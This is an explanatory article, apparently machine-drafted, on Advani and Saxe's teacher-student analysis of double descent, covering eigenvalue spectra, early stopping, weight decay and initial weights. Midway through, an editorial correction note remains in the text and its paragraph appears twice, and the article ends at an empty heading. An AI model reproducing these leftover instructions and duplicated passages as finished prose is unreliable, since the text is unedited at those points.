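# Advani and Saxe on double descent: how the ratio of parameters to samples governs generalisation in single-hidden-layer networks

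## The question, the teacher–student model and what was known before

Double descent is a pattern in how the test error of statistical models and neural networks changes with their size. Test error is the average error on new examples from the same source as the training data. As a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again. In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Madhu Advani and Andrew Saxe (2017) tied the peak to the number of trainable parameters relative to the number of training samples. They found that either shrinking or enlarging the network can avoid the peak. The pattern was not yet called double descent when they wrote.

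Advani and Saxe started from a puzzle about the size of neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the outputs match the known labels of a set of examples, and any remaining mismatch is the training error. In textbook statistics, the expected error on new examples, or test error, is made up of bias, variance and unpredictable noise. Bias is the error from a model too simple to capture the underlying rule, and variance is the error from fitting the accidents of a particular sample. Adding parameters tends to reduce bias but increase variance. For example, a straight line through ten noisy points misses any curve in the data, while a polynomial with ten coefficients passes through all ten points, noise included, and usually swings wildly between them. By this reasoning, the best model should lie somewhere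 between the two, with fewer parameters than samples.

VGG, a well-known image-recognition network, has 155 million parameters and trains on the 1.2 million images of the ImageNet collection. It has about 130 parameters per training image, yet it classifies new images well. Such networks are able to memorise their training data, so a lack of capacity does not explain this. Advani and Saxe cite experiments, also from 2017, in which large networks reached zero training error on randomly scrambled labels, although the same kind of network predicts well after training on the true ones. In the 37steps blog post *curse of dimensionality*, a teacher of pattern recognition recalls that he told students for 25 years to avoid high-dimensional data when samples are few, then dropped the lesson because it was wrong. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*,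 still write that classical theory often fails to explain highly overparameterised networks, which have far more trainable parameters than samples.

### Teacher and student

With photographs, nobody knows the true rule behind the labels or how much noise they contain. Advani and Saxe therefore worked mainly with the teacher–student model, which physicists had used since the late 1980s. One network, the teacher, generates the labels, and a second, the student, trains on them. Because experimenters build the teacher themselves, they can measure the student's errors against a known rule.

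In the simplest version both networks are linear and have no hidden layer. An example is a list x of N random inputs. The teacher multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds some noise, which gives the label

y = w̄ · x + ε.

The student has N weights w and predicts ŷ = w · x. Advani and Saxe drew the teacher's weights at random with variance σ_w² and the noise with variance σ_ε², and defined the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as σ_w²/σ_ε². They gave each input a variance of 1/N, so the teacher's output before noise has variance σ_w², and the SNR is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance in the labels. At an SNR of 5, the value in their main linear simulations, five sixths of the variance in the labels comes from the teacher's rule. The other sixth is noise, so even a perfect copy of the teacher would have a test error of σ_ε². An SNR of zero corresponds to the scrambled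 labels above.

Training lowers the training error, (1/P) Σ (y − ŷ)², which is the squared miss averaged over the P samples. Gradient descent does this in small steps. At each step it computes how the training error would respond to a change in each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If X is the table of all P inputs, y the row of all P labels, and the steps are very small, the weights follow

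τ dw/dt = (y − wX)Xᵀ,

where τ sets the speed. The bracket holds the student's current misses, and the factor Xᵀ passes each miss back to the inputs that contributed to it.

The student trains on the same P samples at every step, so longer training can increase its test error. Advani and Saxe point out that this could not happen with fresh examples at each step, because the student would then, on average, follow the gradient of the test error itself.

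A linear student can only represent weighted sums of its inputs. A network with a single hidden layer places Nh hidden units between the inputs and the output. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and, in Advani and Saxe's simulations, passes it on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU). The output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. N now counts only the trainable weights. With 15 inputs and 300 samples, a student whose first layer stays fixed at its random starting values has as many trainable weights as samples when it has 300 hidden units. If both layers are trained, each hidden unit adds 16 trainable weights, so the two numbers are equal at about 19 units.

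The hidden layer also makes it possible to vary the student's size while holding the teacher and the data fixed, as the original question requires. In the linear model, N sets the number of inputs, teacher weights and student weights alike, so a larger student also means a different task.

Advani and Saxe use α = P/N, the number of samples per parameter, which is the inverse of the parameter-to-sample ratio. Overparameterised networks have α below 1 (about 0.008 for VGG) and underparameterised ones have α above 1. Large networks therefore appear on the left of a graph plotted against α, but on the right of one plotted against the number of hidden units. Advani and Saxe let P and N grow to infinity together while keeping α fixed. In that limit, the random differences between datasets average out, and one curve describes practically all of them.

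### Eigenvalues in two dimensions

The ratio α affects test error through the shape of the training data, which eigenvalues describe. Suppose the two inputs are readings from two thermometers in the same room, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. On a graph, the readings form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. The covariance matrix records how much each input varies and how far the two vary together. Here its diagonal entries are 1 and its other entries are 0.9. Its eigenvectors point along the axes of the ellipse, and its eigenvalues are the variances along those axes: 1.9 along the diagonal of the graph, where the readings rise together, and 0.1 across it, where they differ. Each eigenvector, together with its eigenvalue, is called a mode.

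Suppose a student learns to predict a label from the two readings. Gradient descent learns each mode at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue, so it learns the effect of the shared temperature nineteen times faster than the effect of the disagreement. Noise also causes more error in the weak mode's weight, because the points hardly spread out in that direction and a small error in the labels changes the fitted slope a lot. After long training, the noise-induced error in a mode's weight has a variance proportional to σ_ε²/λ, where λ is the eigenvalue, so this variance is nineteen times as large for the weak mode as for the strong one.

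If the thermometers always agreed, the second eigenvalue would be zero. The difference between the student's two weights would not affect the training error, so gradient descent would never change it. A single training example also produces a zero eigenvalue, because it constrains the student's two weights in only one direction. The student can't learn the teacher's weights along a direction with a zero eigenvalue, but it doesn't amplify noise there either. A tiny nonzero eigenvalue does amplify noise, and the smaller it is, the more error the noise causes by the end of training. With many random inputs, tiny nonzero eigenvalues are most common when P is close to N, which causes the peak.

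### Overtraining and overfitting from size

Overtraining is a rise in test error as a network trains for longer on the same data. Overfitting from size, which Advani and Saxe call simply "overfitting", is a rise in test error as the network gets larger, when training at each size stops where test error is lowest.

A network can overtrain without there being any overfitting from size. Suppose a network with 300 hidden units reaches a test error of 1.5 early in training and later rises to 6, while a network with 3,000 units reaches 1.4 at its best. The smaller network has overtrained badly, but the extra units in the larger one have done no harm. Advani and Saxe reported roughly this combination. Overtraining was worst when the number of parameters matched the number of samples, and they saw no overfitting from size.

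A double-descent curve in model size typically plots late-time error, the test error after training has run until it no longer changes the network. This combines the lowest error a network of each size could have achieved with the error added by further training. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, classifies double descent by the curve's horizontal axis, as model-wise for network size, sample-wise for number of samples and epoch-wise for training time. Older papers often say "overfitting" for all of these. Advani and Saxe are occasionally imprecise too, as when they write that the linear student exhibits overfitting at every α they plot, meaning that its error rises over training time.

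### The peak before 2017

A linear student that starts from zero weights and trains indefinitely converges to the pseudo-inverse solution, the set of weights with the smallest squared training error. If many sets tie, it is the one with the smallest norm. Researchers can compute these weights directly, without training, and those who did found the peak in generalisation error long before anyone connected it with deep networks.

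*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the first experimental observation of double descent to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues found it in artificial data. Loog, Viering and Mey had previously thought that Duin was probably first, in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019). *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, 1989) attributed the poor predictions of the pseudo-inverse solution to the spread of the covariance eigenvalues. In 1990 Opper and colleagues derived, for particular settings with N going to infinity, that this solution improves as soon as α moves away from 1.

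Vallet's graphs were learning curves, in which the model is fixed and the number of samples grows. Modern double-descent graphs are usually what pattern-recognition researchers call feature curves, in which the number of samples is fixed and the model grows. According to Loog and colleagues, Duin's *Classifiers in almost empty spaces* (2000) was the first paper to show such curves for real data, using a linear classifier equivalent to the pseudo-inverse solution. Enlarging the model to improve performance also had a precedent. In the late 1990s Skurichina and Duin did this by adding purely random features to data with as many samples as dimensions. Their *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features* describes how error falls, rises to a maximum where the sample size equals the dimension, and falls again.

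The effect was already called "peaking", a name still used in Krijthe and Loog's *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* (2016), a year before Advani and Saxe's preprint. Neither Duin's experiments nor Opper's theory showed a peak for the support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the margin between two classes instead of minimising squared error. However, *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) cites later work that found double descent in feature curves with the support vector machine's type of loss.

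Physicists had also worked out how the error evolves during training, at least for linear students. In *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons* (1990), Krogh and Hertz solved a noiseless linear teacher–student model. A student starting from zero weights ended with a fraction 1 − α of its initial error when α was below 1, and with no error when α was above 1. The training time needed grew as 1/(√α − 1)², so training became extremely slow near α = 1. They noted that the student learns nothing in directions the samples do not span, and that large initial weights in those directions leave a permanent error. In *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise* (1992), they added noise to the teacher's labels and found that the test error starts to rise after a finite training time. Weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, suppresses this rise. In *Dynamics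 of Training* (1996), Bös and Opper gave exact curves for training and test error at each step. Near α = 1, the number of steps needed to complete training diverged, but the best time to stop was only slightly later than at other values of α.

When Advani and Saxe posted their preprint in October 2017, the peak had been known for 28 years and much of the linear theory was in place. They presented the full time course of learning as a contribution, and they worked it out in more detail than their predecessors, including how the best stopping time depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. But for linear students the time course was not a discovery of 2017, because the equations of Krogh and Hertz already described it.

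[Correction: the paragraph just above, beginning "So when Advani and Saxe posted", slipped into the first person. Delete it; the section continues from here with its replacement.]

When Advani and Saxe posted their preprint in October 2017, the peak in generalisation error had been known for 28 years and much of the linear theory already existed. They presented the full time course of learning as a contribution, and they added detail, such as how the best stopping time depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. But Krogh and Hertz had the essential equations for linear students by 1992, in a paper that Advani and Saxe cite.

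Advani and Saxe's larger novelty was using the solved model to explain why very large networks are safe to train. They checked the explanation on nonlinear students with up to 16,326 hidden units and only 300 samples, on students with both layers trained, and on images of handwritten digits. They also reduced the equations for deep linear networks to a much smaller set. They found that large networks do well if training is stopped in time, and acknowledged that this agreed with numerical experiments by Caruana, Lawrence and Giles from 2001.

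Belkin and colleagues introduced the name "double descent" after the preprint, in a 2019 paper that showed the pattern in two-layer networks and random forests as well as in linear models. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky published the journal version of the preprint in December 2020, under the same title. Haim Sompolinsky, who was thanked in the preprint for discussions, was now an author, and the text had gained a decomposition of the test error and a discussion of double descent. Its claims about precedence were also more modest. Where the preprint listed general results for nonlinear students and teachers as long known, the journal version has "dynamical results".

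## The three regimes of the linear model

Advani and Saxe calculated the test error of a linear student at every moment of training. They split the problem of learning N weights into N separate problems, one for each mode of the training data, and then averaged over the eigenvalues that random data produce. This error depends only on α, the SNR, the training time and the size of the initial weights, which are zero in what follows.

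### One mode at a time

Gradient descent moves the weights according to τ dw/dt = (y − wX)Xᵀ. The labels come from the teacher, so y = w̄X + ε, and substituting this gives

τ dw/dt = (w̄ − w)XXᵀ + εXᵀ.

The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second pulls it towards the noise. The matrix XXᵀ mixes the weights, so how fast one weight changes depends on the errors in all the others. Advani and Saxe removed this mixing by measuring the weights along the eigenvectors of XXᵀ. In the example of the two thermometers, this replaces the weight for each thermometer with one weight for the shared temperature and one for the difference between their readings.

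Let zᵢ be the student's weight along eigenvector i, z̄ᵢ the teacher's weight along it, and λᵢ the eigenvalue. Each zᵢ then follows its own equation,

τ dzᵢ/dt = λᵢ(z̄ᵢ − zᵢ) + √λᵢ ε̃ᵢ,

where ε̃ᵢ is a random number with the same variance as the label noise, σ_ε². The teacher's pull is proportional to λᵢ, but the noise's pull is proportional only to √λᵢ, so noise matters relatively more in weak modes. The two pulls balance at zᵢ = z̄ᵢ + ε̃ᵢ/√λᵢ, where training ends. When λᵢ is 0.01, the final weight misses the teacher's by ten times ε̃ᵢ.

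The student approaches this end point exponentially, at a rate of λᵢ/τ. At time t its remaining error is

z̄ᵢ − zᵢ(t) = z̄ᵢ e^(−λᵢt/τ) − (ε̃ᵢ/√λᵢ)(1 − e^(−λᵢt/τ)).

Test error is the average of the square of this quantity over all the modes, plus the noise in the new label. The teacher's weights and the noise are independent and average to zero, so the cross term disappears from the expected square. This leaves

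E(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ [σ_w² e^(−2λᵢt/τ) + (σ_ε²/λᵢ)(1 − e^(−λᵢt/τ))²] + σ_ε².

The σ_w² term is the part of the teacher's rule that the student has not yet learned, and it decays. The σ_ε²/λᵢ term is the noise the student has fitted, and it grows. Overtraining begins when the second term grows faster than the first shrinks.

With a teacher variance of 1 and an SNR of 5, σ_ε² is 0.2. Each mode's error starts at 1 and ends at 0.2/λ, where λ is the mode's eigenvalue. The error falls to 0.1 for a mode with λ = 2 but rises to 20 for one with λ = 0.01. Training to the end makes a mode worse than leaving its weight at zero whenever λ is below 0.2, or in general below 1/SNR. But the strong mode finishes learning within a few τ, while the weak mode takes around 100τ to do most of its damage. Stopping early can therefore keep the strong mode's improvement and avoid most of the damage from the weak one.

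If λᵢ is exactly zero, both pulls vanish and the weight keeps its initial value. Advani and Saxe call the directions with zero eigenvalues the frozen subspace. Each frozen direction adds a constant σ_w² to the sum but no fitted noise, so it can't cause overtraining. Advani and Saxe note in the journal version that all the original weights typically change during training, and that the frozen directions become visible only after the rotation into modes.

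The eigengap is the distance between zero and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, λ_min. A large eigengap limits the noise that any mode can absorb. It also shortens training, which takes time of order τ/λ_min.

### The eigenvalues of random data

Marchenko and Pastur worked out in 1967 which eigenvalues to expect from independent random inputs. As N and P grow with α fixed, the histogram of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ settles into a definite shape, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Its nonzero part has the density

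ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πλ)

between the edges λ₋ = (√α − 1)² and λ₊ = (√α + 1)², and is zero elsewhere. When α is below 1, a further fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues sits exactly at zero, because P samples can span at most P of the N directions.

At α = 1/2, half of the eigenvalues are zero and the others lie between 0.086 and 2.91. At α = 2, none are zero and they lie between 0.17 and 5.83. Both cases have an eigengap, which separates zero from the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. At α = 1, the distribution runs from 0 to 4 with no gap, and its density grows without limit as the eigenvalues approach zero. About 6% of the eigenvalues are below 0.01, and about 0.6% below 0.0001.

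Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains why the tiny eigenvalues appear when the number of samples matches the number of weights. Suppose a student with 300 weights already has 299 samples, which span every direction but one. On average, only 1/300 of a new random sample's squared length lies in the missing direction. Training can now change the weights in that direction, but because the sample's component there is so small, the student needs a large weight to match the new label, including its noise. With 100 samples, two thirds of a new sample's squared length would lie in unexplored directions on average, while with 600, the data would already cover every direction well.

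At α = 1 the average error is infinite because, as eigenvalues approach zero, the error each one causes grows faster than their number falls. Eigenvalues below 0.0001 are ten times rarer than those below 0.01, but each causes an error of at least 2,000 instead of at least 20. The density of eigenvalues near zero is 1/(π√λ) and the final error of a mode is 0.2/λ, so the average error contains an integral of λ^(−3/2) down to zero, which diverges.

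The test error at α = 1 diverges only as training time goes to infinity, because the modes that cause the divergence are also the slowest to learn. By time t, training has fitted the noise mainly in modes with eigenvalues above about τ/t, so the error eventually grows like the square root of t. At SNR 5, the error is about 1.5 after 100τ and 4.3 after 1,000τ. Students at α = 1/2 and α = 2 have practically stopped changing by 100τ.

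### Error after long training

After unlimited training, the student has learned everything outside the frozen subspace and fitted all the noise it can. The average of 1/λ under the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, with frozen modes counted as zero, is α/(1 − α) below α = 1 and 1/(α − 1) above it. The late-time error is therefore

σ_w²(1 − α) + σ_ε² α/(1 − α) + σ_ε² for α below 1, and

σ_ε² α/(α − 1) for α above 1.

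With a teacher variance of 1 and an SNR of 5, these expressions become (1 − α) + 0.2α/(1 − α) + 0.2 and 0.2α/(α − 1). The table shows their values for a student with 300 weights.

| Samples | α | Error from frozen directions | Error from fitted noise | Noise in new labels | Late-time test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
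| 150 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 240 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 270 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 2.10 |
| 300 | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0.20 | infinite |
| 330 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| 360 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 600 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

A predictor that always outputs zero has an error of 1.2, the same as a student with no samples. Between α = 0.8 and α = 1.2, the fully trained student has a higher error than this. In general, this range runs from 1 − 1/SNR to 1 + 1/SNR, so less noisy labels make it narrower.

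These limits come from Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, where "ridgeless" means without a penalty on large weights. They credit Advani and Saxe with studying the same basic model, and prove the late-time formulas under weaker assumptions. The inputs must be independent, with equal variances and without very heavy tails, but they need not follow a bell curve. The paper also extends the theory to correlated inputs and bounds how far the error with a finite dataset can be from the predicted error.

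The top rows of the table show the limits of overparameterisation. As α goes to 0, the fitted noise disappears, but the error climbs back to 1.2. Starting from zero, gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the samples, and these can be smaller when the fit is spread over more inputs. At α = 0.1, the squared length of the student's weights is 12% of the teacher's. Noise has little effect on such a student because its predictions are all close to zero.

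Having more parameters than samples therefore moves the student away from the peak but doesn't make its predictions good. If the noise is at least as strong as the signal, no fully trained overparameterised student does better than always predicting zero. At SNR 5, the best overparameterised student, at α = 0.55, has an error of 0.89, more than double the error at α = 2. A linear student with VGG's α of 0.008 would have an error of 1.19 at the same SNR. VGG itself predicts well, so something that this model leaves out must explain its success.

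Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns against treating the return to 1.2 as a prediction about deep networks. That return depends on fixed features and on inputs that vary equally in all directions, whereas deep networks can learn new features and exploit structure in their inputs.

### How far the calculation holds

Advani and Saxe checked the theory by training simulated students with 300 weights on 150, 300 and 600 samples. They used an SNR of 5, zero initial weights and 20 trials. The predicted training and test errors closely followed the simulated ones throughout training. The simulated data satisfied every assumption of the theory, so the match is mainly evidence that formulas derived for infinitely many weights are accurate with 300. It does not show whether real data behave the same way.

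*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) later derived the exact expected error for any finite size, assuming Gaussian inputs and noise. For 300 weights, the formula gives 0.901 with 150 samples and 0.401 with 600, compared with 0.9 and 0.4 in the infinite limit. With 299, 300 or 301 samples, the expected error is infinite. This expectation averages over all possible datasets and is dominated by a few nearly degenerate ones. Any particular student ends with a finite error, although it may be enormous.

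In *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026) derived the Marchenko–Pastur distribution by a different method, dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the many interacting weights with one typical weight that responds to random noise and to its own past. Eigenvalues are enough to explain the plain linear student's test error, but Bordelon and Pehlevan found that when a fixed random layer sits between the inputs and the trained weights, test error can rise and fall during training for reasons other than small eigenvalues amplifying label noise.

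The journal version of Advani and Saxe's paper gives the error formula for an arbitrary distribution of eigenvalues, but the formula counts every direction equally, which is correct only if new inputs vary equally in every direction. When inputs are correlated, an error in a weight adds more to the prediction error along directions where new inputs vary more. Hastie and colleagues' general formulas account for this, and they also include the effect of whether the teacher's weights align with the directions in which inputs vary most.

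Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) begin *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* with ordinary linear regression before turning to quantum models. They prove that the peak stays where parameters equal samples if a certain measure of correlation grows more slowly than the number of inputs. Otherwise, the peak may shift unpredictably. Far beyond the peak, their upper bound on the error grows with the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' true covariance.

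### When more samples hurt

In the table, the error more than doubles between 150 and 270 samples. A student with 150 samples would need about 386 in total before the extra data improved its predictions. In this range, each new sample unfreezes one direction, which removes a fixed amount of error, 1/300 of the teacher's variance. But its noise adds more error the closer the sample count is to the threshold. At 270 samples, one more sample removes 0.003 of frozen error and adds about 0.07 of fitted noise.

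Nakkiran demonstrated the effect with 1,000 weights and an SNR of 100, averaging over 50 trials. As he added samples, test error fell, rose to a peak at 1,000 samples, and then fell again. Adding samples increases the late-time error when α is between 1 − 1/√SNR and 1. This range starts at 0.9 for Nakkiran's SNR of 100 and at 0.55 for an SNR of 5. If noise is at least as strong as signal, the range includes every α below 1.

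An average curve might hide large differences between individual datasets. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives how the error is distributed around its average at finite sample sizes. Under certain assumptions, comparing the resulting confidence intervals confirms that more data can increase the error.

Extra samples can increase test error even though they contain useful information, because a student network that must fit every label exactly uses them badly. Early stopping or weight decay prevents most of this increase.

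### When only the student grows

The linear model is a poor guide to choosing network size, because enlarging the student also enlarges the teacher. With 300 samples, late-time error rises from 0.4 to 0.9 when the student grows from 150 weights to 600, but the larger student must also recover four times as many unknown weights.

Hastie and colleagues separated the student's size from the difficulty of its task within the linear model. In their variant, the teacher's output depends on many inputs, and the student receives only some of them. A larger student receives more inputs, while the teacher and the total signal stay the same. If the inputs are independent, the hidden ones act exactly like additional label noise because the student cannot predict their contribution. A larger student therefore has less noise to fit, so the lowest error can occur beyond the peak.

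The size of the benefit depends on how quickly new inputs reveal the signal. In one of their examples, the share of the signal hidden from the student is (1 + N/P)^(−a), where N now counts only the inputs the student receives. With a = 1, a student with as many inputs as samples has access to half the signal. At an SNR of 5, the best student then has about 5.3 times as many weights as samples, but its test error is 1.12, barely better than the 1.2 from predicting zero. Adding more weights makes the test error rise again.

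Belkin and colleagues studied a similar case with 40 samples, 100 inputs in total and an SNR of 25. If the student receives inputs in random order, its error starts at 1.04 with no inputs, rises towards the peak at 40, and then falls to its lowest value, 0.67, with all 100. Students with 1 to 40 inputs all do worse than always predicting zero.

The order of the inputs can reverse this conclusion. Belkin and colleagues also considered a teacher whose squared weights fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, with a student that receives the most important inputs first. By their formula, error reaches a minimum of about 0.12 with 14 inputs and is 0.67 with all 100. Someone who knows which inputs matter should therefore choose a small student. A large student makes sense when many inputs are useful but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

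In another of Hastie and colleagues' models, test error beyond the peak falls steadily as the student gains inputs, and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many. The labels depend on a small number of hidden variables, 20 in their plots, and every input is a noisy reading of those variables. More inputs therefore determine the variables more precisely, just as adding noisy thermometers to the same few rooms would give a better estimate of their temperatures. The teacher's rule lies along the strongest modes of the data here, so the student can learn it from few samples even though most directions in its weight space stay frozen.

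## Overtraining and its remedies: early stopping, weight decay and small initial weights

At α = 1, the test error becomes infinite if the student trains forever. At an SNR of 5, the test error of a student with as many weights as samples falls to about 0.57 after 3τ, then rises. Advani and Saxe studied stopping training early and penalising large weights as ways to keep the lower error. They found that early stopping works well for large students only if the initial weights are small.

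### The best time to stop

Modes with small eigenvalues are the slowest to learn and eventually gain the most error from fitted noise. Early in training they gain the least, because this error initially grows roughly as σ_ε²λ(t/τ)². With a teacher variance of 1 and an SNR of 5, as in all the examples below, fitted noise eventually adds an error of 20 to a mode with λ = 0.01, but only 0.017 by 3τ.

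The best stopping time for a single mode follows from its error formula. Let x = e^(−λt/τ) be the fraction of the way that the weight still has to go. The mode's expected error is then

σ_w²x² + (σ_ε²/λ)(1 − x)².

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives x = 1/(1 + SNR·λ), which the student reaches at

t = (τ/λ) log(SNR·λ + 1).

At that moment the mode's error is σ_w²/(1 + SNR·λ). For every mode outside the frozen subspace, this is below σ_w², the error from leaving the weight at zero. A little training therefore reduces the error even in modes where long training would raise it above σ_w².

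No single stopping time is best for every mode. The best time is 1.2τ for a mode with λ = 2 and 4.9τ for one with λ = 0.01. These times differ much less than the times the modes need to finish learning, which grow as 1/λ without limit. The best stopping time never exceeds SNR·τ, here 5τ, however small the eigenvalue. Early stopping works, though it is crude, because a compromise time adds little error. If training stops at 3τ, the two modes have errors of 0.100 and 0.959, compared with 0.091 and 0.952 at their own best times.

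The best stopping time is later when the labels are cleaner. In the journal version, Advani and Saxe found that it closely followed τ log(SNR + 1) at α = 0.05, where the nonzero eigenvalues cluster around 1. This gives 1.8τ at an SNR of 5 and 4.6τ at an SNR of 100. The logarithmic rule fits worst near α = 1, where many modes have an SNR·λ far below 1 and their best stopping time grows in proportion to the SNR. At an SNR of 100, the best stopping time for the whole student is longest near α = 1, because the labels are clean enough that even weak modes are worth learning.

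### Weight decay

Weight decay changes what training minimises. The student now minimises

½‖y − wX‖² + ½γ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Statisticians call this ridge regression or L2 regularisation. When training ends, each mode's weight is λ/(λ + γ) times what it would have been without the penalty, so a fraction γ/(λ + γ) is missing. With γ = 1/SNR, this fraction equals 1/(1 + SNR·λ), which is exactly the best value of x above. A single penalty strength therefore suits every mode at once. At an SNR of 5, it preserves 91% of the weight in a mode with λ = 2 and 5% in one with λ = 0.01. A student that could stop each mode separately would do equally well.

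If the inputs, the noise and the teacher's weights are all Gaussian, no method has a lower expected test error than weight decay at this strength. The resulting student is the average of all possible teachers, each weighted by how probable the samples make it. Its test error is

(σ_w²/2)[1 − α − γ + √((γ + α − 1)² + 4γ)] + σ_ε².

The table compares this optimum with the late-time error and with the lowest error that early stopping can reach, calculated from Advani and Saxe's formulas at an SNR of 5.

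| α | Late-time error | Best stopping time | Error at that time | Error with optimal weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 2.7τ | 0.826 | 0.822 |
| 1 | infinite | 3.1τ | 0.568 | 0.558 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.4τ | 0.354 | 0.348 |

With optimal weight decay, the peak disappears and error falls steadily as α rises, so extra samples always help. Advani and Saxe report that early stopping comes within 3% of the optimum at this SNR. The gap is largest near α = 1, where the eigenvalues are most spread out and a single stopping time suits them least well.

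The best amount of regularisation also determines how large the weights should become. At α = 1 and an SNR of 5, the optimal student's average squared weight is 64% of the teacher's. This share approaches zero as the labels become noisier, and it approaches 100% as they become cleaner if there are at least as many samples as weights. Advani and Saxe use this to explain a puzzling result from the 2017 experiments on scrambled labels. The experimenters trained linear students on two transformations of the same inputs, and the student with larger weights sometimes predicted better, although theory usually associates small weights with good generalisation. If one transformation reveals more of the signal, the student trained on it should have larger weights.

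### Which remedy is better depends on the teacher

Early stopping at time t and weight decay with penalty strength γ = τ/t shrink the weights by similar amounts. In a mode with λt/τ = 1, early stopping leaves the student with 63% of the final weight, and weight decay leaves it with 50%. Both figures are near λt/τ for much weaker modes and near 100% for much stronger ones. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, used this pairing of γ and t to show that early stopping has at most 1.69 times the error of weight decay, not counting the noise in new labels. The result requires a random teacher with no preferred direction. In the example at α = 1, the ratio between the two optimal errors is only 1.03.

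Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, made the same assumption about the teacher and proved that, with weight decay at or above the optimal strength, test error falls at every step of training, so overtraining disappears and there is no stopping time to choose. Without weight decay, early stopping never quite reaches the optimum except in trivial cases. The optimal strength depends on the signal and noise variances, which are unknown in practice, but they show how to estimate both from the training data. This takes less computation than the usual method of testing many strengths on held-out examples.

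Their guarantee fails if the teacher's weights line up with the strongest mode of the data, and such teachers can reverse the ranking. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, compared the methods without assuming a random teacher, though they required a truly linear rule with added noise and some technical conditions on the inputs. In every such problem, the avoidable error of suitably stopped gradient descent is at most a constant multiple of weight decay's. In some of these problems, however, weight decay's avoidable error falls more slowly than early stopping's as samples accumulate, by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size, even at the best penalty strength.

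The difference comes from strong modes. When λt/τ is 10, early stopping leaves 0.005% of the teacher's weight unlearned, but the matching weight decay leaves 9%. This gap matters a great deal if most of the signal is in the strong modes, but hardly at all if the signal is spread evenly over all modes. Weight decay is therefore optimal for Advani and Saxe's teacher but not for linear students in general. Early stopping is not always the best alternative either. Wu and colleagues also constructed problems in which a single pass through the data does far better than optimally stopped gradient descent on the full dataset.

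### Initial weights

So far the student's weights have started at zero. If they start at random values with variance σ_0², the student's expected squared distance from the teacher in each mode starts at σ_w² + σ_0² instead of σ_w². Training has to remove this extra distance, but it can't do so in the frozen subspace.

Advani and Saxe estimated the effect by putting σ_w² + σ_0² in place of σ_w² in the formula for optimal weight decay. This is an approximation to early stopping, which keeps the student near its starting point. Ordinary weight decay pulls towards zero and, as Stark and Steinberger's solution confirms, eventually erases the initial weights in every direction, frozen ones included. The laws below therefore apply to students that rely on early stopping alone. When the noise is weak, their test error is approximately

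(σ_w² + σ_0²)(1 − α) + σ_ε² for α below 1,

σ_ε√(σ_w² + σ_0²) + σ_ε² for α = 1, and

σ_ε² α/(α − 1) for α above 1.

Below α = 1, the error grows linearly with the variance of the initial weights, because training never changes the weights along a fraction 1 − α of the directions and the initial error there remains. Above α = 1, training changes the weights along every direction, and none is very slow, so the effect of the initial weights eventually disappears.

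The square root at α = 1 comes from modes that learn, but too slowly to finish before the error from fitting noise outweighs the benefit of further training. These are roughly the modes with eigenvalues below σ_ε²/(σ_w² + σ_0²). The share of eigenvalues below a small threshold is proportional to the square root of that threshold. Multiplying this share by the error of each unlearned mode, σ_w² + σ_0², gives a total error proportional to σ_ε√(σ_w² + σ_0²).

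If the initial weights are as large as the teacher's and the SNR is 5, the full formula gives errors of 1.35, 0.74 and 0.37 for α = 1/2, 1 and 2, compared with 0.82, 0.56 and 0.35 from zero initial weights. At α = 1/2, the overparameterised student does worse than one that always predicts zero, which has an error of 1.2. Early stopping cannot fix this, because most of the extra error comes from weight directions that training never changes.

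Small initial weights have no drawback in a student without hidden layers, but they slow training in deeper students. In a linear network with several layers, the first layer learns at a speed proportional to the product of the later layers' weights, so training begins with a long plateau if all the weights start near zero. In the journal version, Advani and Saxe suggest that this trade-off may explain why some initialisations of practical networks train quickly but generalise poorly.

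### How long it takes to memorise noise

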